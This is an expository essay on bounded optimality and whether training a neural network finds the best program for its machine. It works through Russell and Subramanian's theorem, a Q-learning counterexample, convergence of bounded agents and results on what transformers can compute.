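# Does training a neural network find the best program for its machine? Machine learning as a search for bounded-optimal agents

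## Bounded optimality, and how training a network resembles a search for the best program

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs that must act with limited computing power. An agent program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine does better in the same environments. AI researchers were using the term by 1987, and Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined it precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

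Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose programs come from training rather than from a programmer writing them line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's answers score well. This looks a lot like a search for the best program a given machine can run, and Russell argued in the 1990s that learning can bring an agent close to such a program. Whether training does this for real networks is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

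### Agents, machines and programs

An agent is anything that receives inputs and acts. Its *agent function* specifies the next action for every possible sequence of inputs so far. For a chess computer, the function gives a move (or no move yet) for every course a game could have taken up to that instant. It doesn't describe how the agent arrives at its actions.

A program running on a machine determines how an agent computes its actions. The *machine*, M, is a fixed interpreter with limited speed and memory (Russell and Subramanian call it the architecture). At every clock tick, it takes the program, the program's current internal state and the newest input, executes a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. If the program needs more time, the action for that tick may be to do nothing. The *program space* is the finite set of programs that can run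 on M, and each program produces one agent function when run on M.

Most agent functions have no such program. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but Russell and Subramanian call it *feasible* on M only if some program on M returns that output at the right moment. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would, in principle, find the perfect chess move, but on a personal computer under tournament rules it would run out of time.

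The last ingredient is the *task environment*: the environments the agent may face, their probabilities, and the measure that scores its behaviour. The designer supplies that measure from outside, and the program need not contain any representation of it. The *value* V of a program l is its expected score. With E for the set of environments and p(e) for the probability of each environment e in it,

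V(l, M, E) = the sum, over all e in E, of p(e) × V(l, M, e).

The bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in the program space of M,

where "argmax" stands for the program that attains the maximum, as opposed to the maximum score itself.

A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite set of programs always has a best member, or several tied for best. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says he wanted a definition of intelligence that necessarily has a solution. But finding the solution can be hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, which allows 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them plays the best tournament chess that this computer can play, but nobody knows which.

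The definition applies to whole programs rather than single actions. Russell's reason is that a limited agent often cannot calculate its best action, so a rule telling it to take that action gives it no usable guidance. One can still ask which program does best on average. A bounded-optimal chess program may therefore blunder in particular positions, and on a weak enough machine it may play terribly throughout.

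For any other program l, the *shortfall* is the value it leaves on the table:

shortfall of l = V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E).

It is zero for a bounded-optimal program and positive for all the rest. (Russell and Subramanian's name for it is "utility deficit".)

### Two rules and an unknown deadline

Suppose a machine can run two rules. The quick rule takes 1 second and gives an answer of quality 0.6, meaning an expected score of 0.6 if the machine acts on it. The slow rule takes 4 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.9. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a signal announces it when it comes. The machine then acts on the best answer it has finished, or scores 0 if it has none. If no rule runs twice, there are five possible programs: run neither rule, run either one alone, or run both in either order.

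| Program | Best answer ready | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run nothing | none | 0 |
| Quick | 0.6 from second 1 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Slow | 0.9 from second 4 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Slow, then quick | 0.9 from second 4 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.6 from second 1, 0.9 from second 5 | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69 |

In the last row, the deadline has a 0.4 probability of falling between seconds 1 and 5, when only the quick answer is ready, and a 0.5 probability of falling after second 5. That program is bounded-optimal, while either rule alone has a shortfall of 0.15.

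The best program depends on the machine and the environment. On a machine with room for only one rule, 0.54 is the best possible value, so the quick rule has no shortfall, although its behaviour hasn't changed. If the deadline always comes at second 4, the slow rule alone is worth 0.9 and the previous best program only 0.6, because its slow answer arrives a second late. Adding rules doesn't always help. In Russell and Subramanian's example, three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, under the same ten-second uniform deadline. Running all three in order is worth 0.25, the same as running the middle rule alone.

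They applied the calculation to a machine that reads postcodes on letters. The rules are forty neural networks with run times from 1 to 40, a network's quality is its chance of reading the code correctly, and the deadline is the arrival of the next letter. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network, with no extra hardware. This was a simulation in which they assumed how accuracy rises with run time, so the 7% is an illustration rather than a measurement of a real sorter.

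Forty rules can form 2^40 sequences (about a trillion), even counting only those in order of increasing quality. Russell and Subramanian's method builds the best sequence from a table of shorter ones, and for forty rules it needs on the order of a million steps. It works because the problem has a simple structure and the designer knows every rule's quality and run time beforehand. Nobody has a comparable method for a large neural network.

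### What training does

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the name of the object in the image. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, and the adjustable numbers in it are called *weights*. Training changes the weights but not the layout of the chain, and the same layout computes a different function when its weights are different.

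Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, compared training a network with ordinary programming in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. People write the network's layout, a skeleton that marks out a region of program space. Training searches that region, and the final weights are the code. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the layout and the hardware under it correspond to the machine, and the weights are the program. One can draw that line elsewhere, and the size of the shortfall depends on where. The program space is finite here too, since a million 16-bit weights have 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Karpathy also points out that each pass through a typical network takes the same number of operations and the same memory. Within one layout, then, all the candidate programs take equally long per pass and differ only in quality. A language model can still vary its total computation, since it makes one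 pass for each piece of text it produces and can produce more or fewer pieces.

Training compares settings of the weights by their *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The simplest loss, which *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) analyses, is the number of errors on the training examples. But this number changes in jumps, and the usual training method needs a slope to follow, so practitioners generally use a smooth substitute, such as one that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability.

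*Gradient descent* repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, and its one training example has input 2 and answer 6. If the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², then at w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so increasing w reduces the loss. A step of one tenth of the slope takes w to 2.6 and the loss to 0.64, and the next step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. The procedure is the same with a billion weights, but each step computes a billion slopes, usually from a small batch of examples.

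In this toy case, every downhill path leads to w = 3, the best weight. Training a real network isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* describes this training as highly non-convex, which means the loss surface may have many separate valleys rather than a single bowl. The slope at one point gives no information about how deep the other valleys are.

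The training examples or episodes come from a probability distribution called the *training distribution*, which takes the place of the probabilities p(e) in the definition of value. The substitution is imperfect because training uses only a finite sample from this distribution, and because the situations in which people later use the network may follow a different one.

Computation is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, with a capital S, which is a rate per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines *training compute* as the total number of operations needed to train a model. *Running compute* is the number of operations the trained network then uses to produce its answers. For language models,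 *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates training FLOP as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (the word-pieces of the training text), and notes that the multiplier is usually between five and eight. By that formula, training a small model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 33 hours on hardware that sustains 10^15 operations a second. The definition of bounded optimality takes into account the resources a program uses when it runs, but not the training compute used to find it.

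### How far the likeness goes

Russell and Subramanian's agents act in a world that changes while they compute, but the definition also covers the many trained networks that only answer questions. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of ideal agents, treats a predictor as an agent whose only act is its prediction, with reward 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward per prediction is then the expected accuracy. Prediction is simpler than chess because a prediction doesn't affect later rewards, so the agent never has to give up something now for a gain later.

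Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) also treats training as a search for programs. Furman likens the network's layout to a configurable chip, a generic grid of components that an engineer can wire into many different circuits, and the weights to the wiring. His central hypothesis is that training finds simple programs, built up from small parts, that explain the data. This hypothesis neither implies bounded optimality nor follows from it. Russell and Subramanian count anything that runs on the machine as a program, including a network that has only stored the answers to its training examples, but such a network isn't the kind of program Furman means. And a simple program that explains the data well might still score lower than a messy one that fits the same machine.

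Furman also grants that gradient descent is nothing like going through programs one by one. The table above does that for five programs, using the true value of each. Gradient descent has only the local slope and an estimate of the loss at one setting of the weights, based on some examples. Settings it never comes near don't affect the outcome, and the best program may be among them.

So we have to ask how far the trained network falls short of the best program. If l is the weights that gradient descent has found, the shortfall is V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E). Its size means little unless we also state the machine M and the task environment E, as the two-rule example showed.

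Nobody can compute this difference for a large network, because nobody knows l_opt, but several kinds of evidence bear on it. If someone finds better weights for the same network, the old weights fell short of the best by at least the amount of the improvement, so comparing weights gives a lower bound. An upper bound requires either a proof, which learning theory offers under assumptions that real networks may not meet, or a task small enough for someone to work out the best answer independently, as in controlled experiments. Scaling measurements track how loss falls as networks, data and training compute grow, but they compare networks of different sizes, so they are weak evidence about whether any one network has its best possible weights. Measurements of the computation a network uses when it runs can reveal operations that a better program would avoid. Researchers who inspect a network's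 internals can sometimes identify the algorithm it runs, and a wasteful algorithm suggests a shortfall, though finding an elegant one doesn't rule that out. Theory and tests of distribution shift matter for the choice of E, because weights that are close to the best for the training distribution may be far from the best for the situations in which people use the network.

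## Russell's argument that learning converges on bounded-optimal programs

Nobody can find a bounded-optimal program for an ordinary computer by trying every candidate. Russell and Subramanian proved that, for a simple kind of agent, learning from experience can produce a program that does nearly as well, and they set a definite limit on how much worse it can be. Russell extended the idea to neural networks in a 1997 article, *Rationality and Intelligence*, with a short argument about running time. The theorem is correct except for a small error in the probability, but it assumes a good learning method and doesn't supply one. The argument about networks has a gap, because training can settle on weights that aren't the best for the network's layout.

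### One rule for each running time

The agents in the theorem run sequences of rules against a deadline, as in the two-rule example. In that example the designer knew the quality of both rules. Here the designer knows the run times and the probability of each possible deadline, but must learn the rules and their qualities from experience.

The agent's experience is divided into episodes. In each episode, the agent receives an input, acts, and gets a score for its action. The environment then resets to a new situation, drawn from the same probability distribution each time. For example, sorting one letter is an episode.

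For every run time from 1 up to the longest that fits the machine, a learning algorithm picks one rule and estimates its quality. One rule per run time is enough, because if two rules take equally long, the worse one never helps. The ordering procedure described earlier then arranges the learned rules into the sequence that is best according to these estimates. A learned rule may be worse than the best rule with the same run time, and bad estimates may lead to a bad sequence even if the rules are excellent.

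The learning algorithm works in a setting that Kearns, Schapire and Sellie named *agnostic learning* in 1992. An agnostic learner makes no assumption about what the correct rule looks like, or about whether the class of rules it searches contains one. It only has to come close to the best rule in the class. Suppose the best rule that runs in one second reads 70% of postcodes. A learner with a tolerance of ε = 0.02 must then return a one-second rule that reads at least 68%. It may fail with a small probability δ, because its sample of episodes could be unrepresentative. As Russell and Subramanian report, Kearns and colleagues showed that such learning is possible for some rule languages, with a number of examples that grows polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the permitted complexity of the rules.

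Estimating a rule's quality is much easier. One runs the rule on fresh episodes and averages the scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of episodes that keeps the error within ε_q, except with probability δ_q:

number of episodes = ln(2/δ_q) / (2ε_q²).

For ε_q = 0.01 and δ_q = 0.01, this comes to about 26,500 episodes per rule.

### The bound and its proof

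Theorem 7 of the 1995 paper says that the program l built in this way satisfies

V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the bounded-optimal program. Take ε = 0.02, ε_q = 0.01, m = 3 and δ = δ_q = 0.01. The shortfall is then at most 0.04, with a stated probability above 0.94.

The proof uses an intermediate program, s. It has the same run times as l_opt, in the same order, but uses the learned rules instead of the best ones. Nobody has to build or identify s.

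1. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its answers, and the weights are the probabilities that the deadline falls while each answer is the best one ready. Since s has the same run times as l_opt, it has the same weights. Each of its rules is at most 0.02 worse, so s is worth at least 0.78.
2. The quality estimates may be up to 0.01 too low, so the *estimated* value of s is at least 0.77.
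3. The ordering procedure chooses the sequence with the highest estimated value. It could have chosen s, so the estimated value of l is also at least 0.77.
4. The estimates for l may be up to 0.01 too high, so l is really worth at least 0.76.

The error ε_q counts twice because the procedure may underrate a good sequence and overrate the one it picks. The chosen program may share no run times with l_opt, because the proof only limits how much worse it scores.

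The printed probability is too high. It allows for errors in m rules, but the ordering procedure considers all n learned rules, and a badly overrated rule with some other run time could get into l. The proof therefore requires all n quality estimates to be accurate, and it supports a probability of at least 1 − mδ − nδ_q. With forty learned rules and the figures above, this bound is 0.57 rather than 0.94. Reducing δ_q to 0.00075 restores 0.94 and takes only about 39,400 episodes per rule instead of 26,500.

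In this theorem, learning converges on a bounded-optimal program in the sense that, with more experience, the four tolerances can all shrink towards zero and the shortfall shrinks with them. Russell and Subramanian present the theorem mainly to illustrate how this can happen. They expected learning to play a large part in discovering optimal designs, whose details might be "rather arcane". Years later, Russell still recommended starting by solving the problem for very restricted machines and environments.

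The simulated mail sorter doesn't test the theorem, because the accuracies of its forty networks came from a formula. A network that runs for t seconds was given an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for one second and 99% for five. The ordering method received these exact figures, so in the theorem's terms ε and ε_q were both zero. The sequence's 7% advantage over the best single network therefore comes entirely from putting given rules in a good order. A second simulation kept the average time between letters at 20 seconds but varied how regularly they arrived. Irregular arrivals hardly affected the sequence but put the single network at a disadvantage. Testing the learning would require training the networks on letters, estimating their accuracies from more letters, and comparing the resulting sequence with the best one possible.

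### Fixed and variable running time

A single neural network with a fixed layout seems like an easier case because there is no sequence to arrange. Russell's 1997 argument concerns such a network trained by *Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When it takes the action, it receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′. It then adjusts the estimate:

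new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the step size, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the new situation is 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Based on the new evidence alone, the estimate would be 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.622. In a small problem, the agent can keep its estimates in a table. In a large one, a neural network computes them, and each adjustment changes the network's weights. The process is in equilibrium when the adjustments cancel out on average.

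Russell argued that the equilibrium of ordinary Q-learning is bounded-optimal if the layout of the network is fixed. Every setting of the weights then takes the same time to compute its estimates, so a learner that ignores computing time ranks the settings in the same order as one that counts it. If training can also change the layout, the candidate networks differ in speed, and the equilibrium need not be bounded-optimal.

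Russell and Subramanian showed that when each second of delay lowers a program's value by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality minus c times its run time. Suppose c is 0.05 and a learner can choose between two network layouts, one with quality 0.80 that takes 1 second and one with quality 0.90 that takes 5 seconds. The faster network is worth 0.75 and the slower one 0.65, so a learner that looks only at decision quality picks the slower one and loses 0.10. The 1995 method avoids this mistake by learning a separate rule for each run time and leaving the trade-off between time and quality to the ordering procedure.

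The argument for fixed layouts requires more than equal running times, which let the learner ignore time but don't guarantee that its equilibrium has the highest value.

A network with a single weight, w, shows the gap. In each episode the agent meets situation A or situation B, with equal probability, and can act or pass. Passing earns 0. Acting earns 2 in A and loses 1 in B. The network estimates the reward for acting as w in A and 3w in B, and the reward for passing as 0 in both. Since the two estimates for acting always have the same sign, this machine can only act in both situations or pass in both. Acting in both earns an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 per episode, so any positive w is bounded-optimal.

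Now let the Q-learner try acting equally often in A and in B. There is no later reward to consider, so it simply moves w to reduce the squared error of its estimates. On average the adjustments are proportional to

(2 − w) + 3 × (−1 − 3w) = −1 − 10w,

which is zero at w = −0.1. At that weight, both estimates for acting are negative, so the agent always passes and earns nothing. The equilibrium has a shortfall of 0.5, even though every setting of the weight takes the same time to run. Gradient descent didn't get stuck either, since w = −0.1 gives the best fit this layout allows. The trouble is that Q-learning makes the *estimates* as accurate as possible, while V scores the *actions*, and when the network can't get all the estimates right these two aims can come apart.

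With a separate weight for each situation, the estimates would settle at 2 and −1. The agent would act only in A and earn 1 per episode on average, more than any other agent could. Russell's conclusion is correct in that case, but only because the machine's limits no longer reduce its performance. Bounded optimality is meant for machines whose limits do reduce performance, and for those we would have to check separately whether the equilibrium is bounded-optimal.

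### Learners outside and inside the agent

Russell's 1997 article also distinguishes two ways of constructing an agent. In *offline* construction, the mechanism that builds the agent isn't part of it, so the limits of the agent's machine don't apply to the mechanism. In *online* construction, the mechanism is part of the agent and has to share the machine with the rest of it.

Theorem 7 concerns offline construction, as Russell and Subramanian point out. The usual way of training a neural network is also offline construction if the weights stay fixed afterwards, so training compute doesn't count against the finished program. This way of counting is generous, but it fits the question of whether the finished program is the best one for its machine.

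An online learner uses some of its operations to improve its rules, which leaves fewer for choosing the current action, and its records of past episodes take up memory. The best program must therefore balance doing well now against learning to do better later, and the right balance depends on how long the agent will be in use. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such an agent may have no largely stable best configuration if its program isn't large enough. It would then have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as it became obsolete. Some program is still best, because the program space is finite, but that program might never stop changing its own rules. The same issue arises in lifelong learning.

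### What convergence means for a bounded agent

Equilibrium needs a careful definition when a learner runs on a limited machine. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) ask what it means for such an agent to have converged. Their agent has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a rule for updating the state after each observation. The internal state covers everything about the agent that can change, including its memory, its weights and the settings of its learning method. The learner is therefore part of the agent, as in Russell's online construction.

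In the classical result for Q-learning, the estimates approach fixed values with probability one if the step size shrinks towards zero in the right way and certain other conditions hold. But an agent with finitely many internal states has only finitely many step sizes, so it can't keep shrinking the step size forever. Abel and colleagues describe it as an open question whether any bounded version of Q-learning converges in the classical sense.

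They propose two other definitions. One concerns behaviour. At any time, there is a smallest number of internal states needed to reproduce everything the agent might do from then on. The agent's behaviour has converged when this number can no longer fall. For example, an agent that switches between two actions for ten steps and then repeats one of them forever needs two states at the start and one state after step ten.

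The other definition is of the agent's *distortion* from a given time onwards, which is the largest difference in its expected performance between two occasions when it is in the same internal state. If distortion is zero, the agent's expected performance changes only when its internal state changes.

An agent can converge in both senses and still perform badly. Suppose it can pull either of two levers, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and it always pulls the worse one. One internal state is enough to describe it and its distortion is zero, but its shortfall is 0.8. Every bounded agent's behaviour converges in every environment, because the number of states needed to describe it can never rise and can't drop below one.

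An agent can also have no shortfall but never reach zero distortion. Abel and colleagues construct a Q-learner for an environment with two situations, one where every action earns −1 and one where every action earns +1. The agent keeps a single set of estimates for both, so it can be in the same internal state before either reward, and its distortion stays above zero forever. Their proof measures performance by the next reward alone, which the agent's choice doesn't affect, so no other agent could do better by this measure.

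People often say that training has converged when the learning curve levels off. A flat curve means that training has stopped producing improvements, and in the example above the curve could level off at w = −0.1.

### Which of the assumptions gradient descent meets

Theorem 7 assumes known running times, stationary experience (episodes whose probabilities never change) and a learner that comes near the best rule in its class. Ordinary network training fits the first assumption well, since the network's architecture fixes how long one pass takes. A model that controls how long it reasons doesn't fit it, because its weights affect its running time as well as its answers.

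Stationarity depends on the kind of training. If the examples are drawn at random from a fixed collection, their probabilities stay the same throughout. In reinforcement learning, a change in the agent's behaviour can change which situations it meets next. Russell and Subramanian called the stationarity requirement "too restrictive" partly for this reason, and noted that little was known about learning when it isn't met. Their episodes also end with the action that earns the score, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose reward depends on a long chain of its own actions.

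The hard part is getting a near-best learner, one that finds weights within ε of the best. Gradient descent has no general guarantee of doing this, and how hard such learning is in principle is a question for learning theory. The difficulty is mainly in searching the possible weights, rather than in getting enough examples. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 55 billion random examples would be enough to estimate the scores of *all* 2^16,000,000 settings to within 0.01, with probability at least 0.99. The setting with the best estimate would then score within 0.02 of the best setting. But nobody can run that many settings, and gradient descent visits only a tiny fraction of them.

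The theorem also reduces to its own assumption when applied to a single network with a fixed layout. There are no rules to arrange, so the estimates of quality play no part, and the theorem implies only that if the learned weights are within ε of the best, the shortfall is at most ε. The theorem mainly shows that nearly optimal parts make a nearly optimal whole, at least when the whole is a sequence of rules with known run times, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find a nearly optimal part.

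Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker target, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. In its average-case form, a program l meets this standard if, for some factor k, l running on a machine k times faster or with k times the memory does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. The standard is only interesting if k isn't enormous. A program that is basically right but wasteful, such as one that repeats work unnecessarily, can still meet it.

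The relaxation doesn't help much with a trained network whose weights and layout stay fixed. A machine four times faster produces the same answers in a quarter of the time. This is useful if the answers were arriving late, but no value of k will correct wrong answers.

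## What counts as the machine, the programs and the score when a network is trained

Russell remarked in 1997 that the boundary between machine and program depends on which programs the designer wants to compare. For a trained network there are at least four sensible places to put it:

- The network's layout is the machine, and the weights are the program.
- A chip with a limit on time or energy is the machine, and the layout and weights together are the program.
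- A chip with a language model's supporting software is the machine, and the program is the network together with its written reasoning, its memory and its use of tools.
- The training cluster is the machine, and the training procedure is the program.

If the limits stay the same, letting more things vary can raise the value of the best program but can't lower it, because all the old candidates are still available. A given network's shortfall from the best program therefore can grow but can't shrink.

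### The layout as the machine

A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, so this machine has at most 2^112,000,000,000 programs, a number with about 34 billion digits. Many of them behave identically. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function they compute.

Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A pass therefore takes about 2 FLOP per weight, or 14 billion FLOP per token for this network. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text.

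How good the network's answers can be depends on what the layout is able to compute. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token of its input and updates all the lists together, layer by layer. In the step called *attention*, each position computes a score for every position it can use, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

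share of position j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all positions).

For example, scores of 0 and 1.1 give shares of about 1/4 and 3/4. The position then receives an average of information from the other positions, weighted by those shares, and a small network processes the result. In transformers that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

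A longer input gives each layer more work to do in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps of a calculation can depend on one another within a pass. Complexity theorists express this limit by comparing a transformer with a circuit of simple gates. The class *TC0* contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

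Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why one pass stays within TC0. A small circuit can do each piece of arithmetic in a layer. Averaging over many positions requires majority gates, but a fixed number of transformer layers still gives a fixed number of gate layers. This argument requires the precision of the network's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. The number format is also part of the machine, because with a constant number of bits the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't determine whether most of their input bits are 1.

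Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, such as whether a passenger can get from one station to another on a rail map. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size probably can't solve this problem in a single pass. This is uncertain because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

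Making the layers wider is unlikely to help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial to get beyond TC0, but a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input length is enough for connectivity, even on maps with one-way links. A logarithm can be enough because each round can double the distance covered. The first round finds the stations at most two stops apart, the second finds those at most four apart, and ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 stops.

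These theorems are about inputs of growing length. A real network has a maximum input length, and with enough layers it might handle every map that fits. So the theorems don't give V(l_opt) for any particular network, but they indicate which tasks are likely to become too hard for one pass as the inputs get longer.

### Programs written directly into weights

Constructing a network's weights directly, without training, can sometimes show that its layout can run a good program. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights.

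Suppose we want to know, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For "xaxx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. In RASP, the programmer marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages the marks. A transformer can do this with one attention step if the selected positions all get equal scores, since softmax then gives them equal shares. The compiler has to find weights that produce those scores and carry the marks to be averaged.

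If compiled weights score higher than trained ones in the same layout, the trained network falls short of the best possible score for that layout by at least the difference. A compiled program with a perfect score is bounded-optimal for that task. But someone has to know the algorithm before compiling it, so this approach works for counting letters and not for writing essays.

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Yang and colleagues used a Boolean version of RASP to determine exactly which languages one restricted kind of transformer can recognise. This kind attends to a single position at a time and has no built-in record of each token's position. It can check whether an a comes before a b, but not whether the number of a's is even.

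Outside such compiled examples, calling the weights a program takes some justification, because programs are discrete and weights vary almost continuously. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) connect the two by placing ordinary programs in a continuous space. They use Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write one square of a tape at a time. A Turing machine's program is a table of rules for what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. They replace each entry with probabilities, such as "move right" with probability 0.9 and "stay" with probability 0.1. Ordinary programs are then corner points of a smooth space, and every point in it has a loss, as every setting of a network's weights does.

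The shape of the loss around a program reflects how the program works. One example is a program that detects whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. Its rules can vary in 30 directions. When the machine runs for two steps, small changes in 24 of these directions have no effect on the loss to second order, and in two further combinations the changes cancel out, which leaves only four directions that affect the loss to second order.

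Bounded optimality counts two programs as tied if they have the same outputs and are equally fast. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over the whole space of settings, so it can still favour one of them if more of the settings near it work almost as well. Murfet and Troiani hypothesise that something similar holds for neural networks, but gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner.

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman describes a related unsolved problem. A network that stores a table of sums and a network that calculates them may give the same answers to a finite set of questions, but we would want to say they run different programs. One can also gradually change the first network's weights into the second's, and there is no natural point at which one program becomes the other. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by counting every setting of the weights as a separate program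 and scoring its behaviour, but the problem remains for anyone who wants to say which *algorithm* a network runs.

### What written reasoning and tools add

Each token a language model produces becomes part of the input for its next pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* later showed that it stays within TC0. If the number of steps is proportional to the input length, the transformer can recognise every regular language, that is, every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in one reading. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems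 that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates the general bounds. With r written steps on an input of length n, a transformer can do anything a Turing machine does in about r steps, but nothing that takes a Turing machine many more than r² + n² steps. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) gives examples of problems that transformers can solve with written steps, including evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations in modular arithmetic. A transformer can't solve these in one pass if a standard conjecture about circuits is correct.

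The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of its steps. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out what is on the current square from these records. It does this in three operations:

1. It adds up the past movements to find the current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position.
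3. It reads off the symbol written at that step.

Suppose the machine starts on square 0, writes X and moves right, then writes Y and moves left. The movements add up to zero, so the machine is back on square 0. It was last there at the first step, so the symbol in front of it is X.

The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, which is divided equally among the highest-scoring positions, and precision that grows with the length of the calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that they analysed what transformers can express, not what they can learn. Gradient descent may never find the weights that carry out the simulation, even though they exist.

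A network that gives an immediate guess about every rail map may be the best program for a machine that allows one pass, and still do much worse than a program that writes out the route station by station. But each extra token takes another 14 billion FLOP in our example, and whether models stop reasoning at the right moment has to be measured. A network with access to tools can pass the map to a standard search routine instead of doing the search in its own weights. The routine visits each station and link about once, so a map with 1,000 stations and 5,000 links takes a few thousand operations.

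With this choice of machine, the designer has to describe the supporting software as precisely as the chip, including how many tokens the model may write, what it can store between tasks, which tools it can call and how long they may run. Otherwise two people can test the same weights and get different shortfalls just because they used different software settings.

### The chip as the machine

If the machine is a chip with a time limit, the possible programs differ in layout as well as weights. Suppose the chip sustains 10^12 operations per second and the model has to produce 50 tokens per second. That allows 20 billion operations per token, enough for about 10 billion weights at 2 FLOP each. Our 7-billion-weight network uses 70% of that. If the extra weights fit in memory, a larger layout of the same general form could reproduce our network by setting them to zero, so the best program with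 the larger layout is at least as good.

The number of FLOP alone doesn't determine speed. The chip also has to fetch the weights from memory, and some layouts make better use of its circuits than others. Engineers searching for a good layout for a phone may therefore time the candidates on the phone and score them on both accuracy and delay. An energy limit works the same way, with joules in place of seconds.

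The chip could also run the search routine without a network. If the task environment consists only of rail maps, the best program for the chip is therefore unlikely to be a neural network. A designer who wants to compare only networks has to exclude ordinary software explicitly. This exclusion matters less when the environment is as broad as the questions people send to a chatbot, because nobody knows how to write ordinary software that answers them well.

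### The training cluster as the machine

The first three choices don't count the computation needed to find the weights. If the machine is the training cluster, that computation has to fit within the cluster's limits. The program is then the whole training procedure, including the code that sets the step size, orders the data and divides the available computation between network size and data. Its value is the average value of the networks it produces.

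A training procedure can be the best available even if the networks it produces are not the best programs for their layout. This can happen, for example, when better weights exist but finding them would take twice the cluster's compute budget.

If the environment contains only one task, the best "training procedure" would do no training, because it could store the best weights in its code and copy them out. The designer can rule this out by limiting the procedure's length to well under the 112 billion bits that the weights occupy, or by including so many possible tasks in the environment that no program could store weights for all of them.

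### When the best training loss isn't the best score

Training reduces a loss, but V uses the score the designer cares about. With an unlimited program space, this difference often does no harm. For example, a predictor that gives the true probability of every answer has the lowest possible average loss on the usual measure, and choosing its most probable answer gives the highest possible accuracy. In a limited program space, the program with the lowest loss can differ from the one with the highest score.

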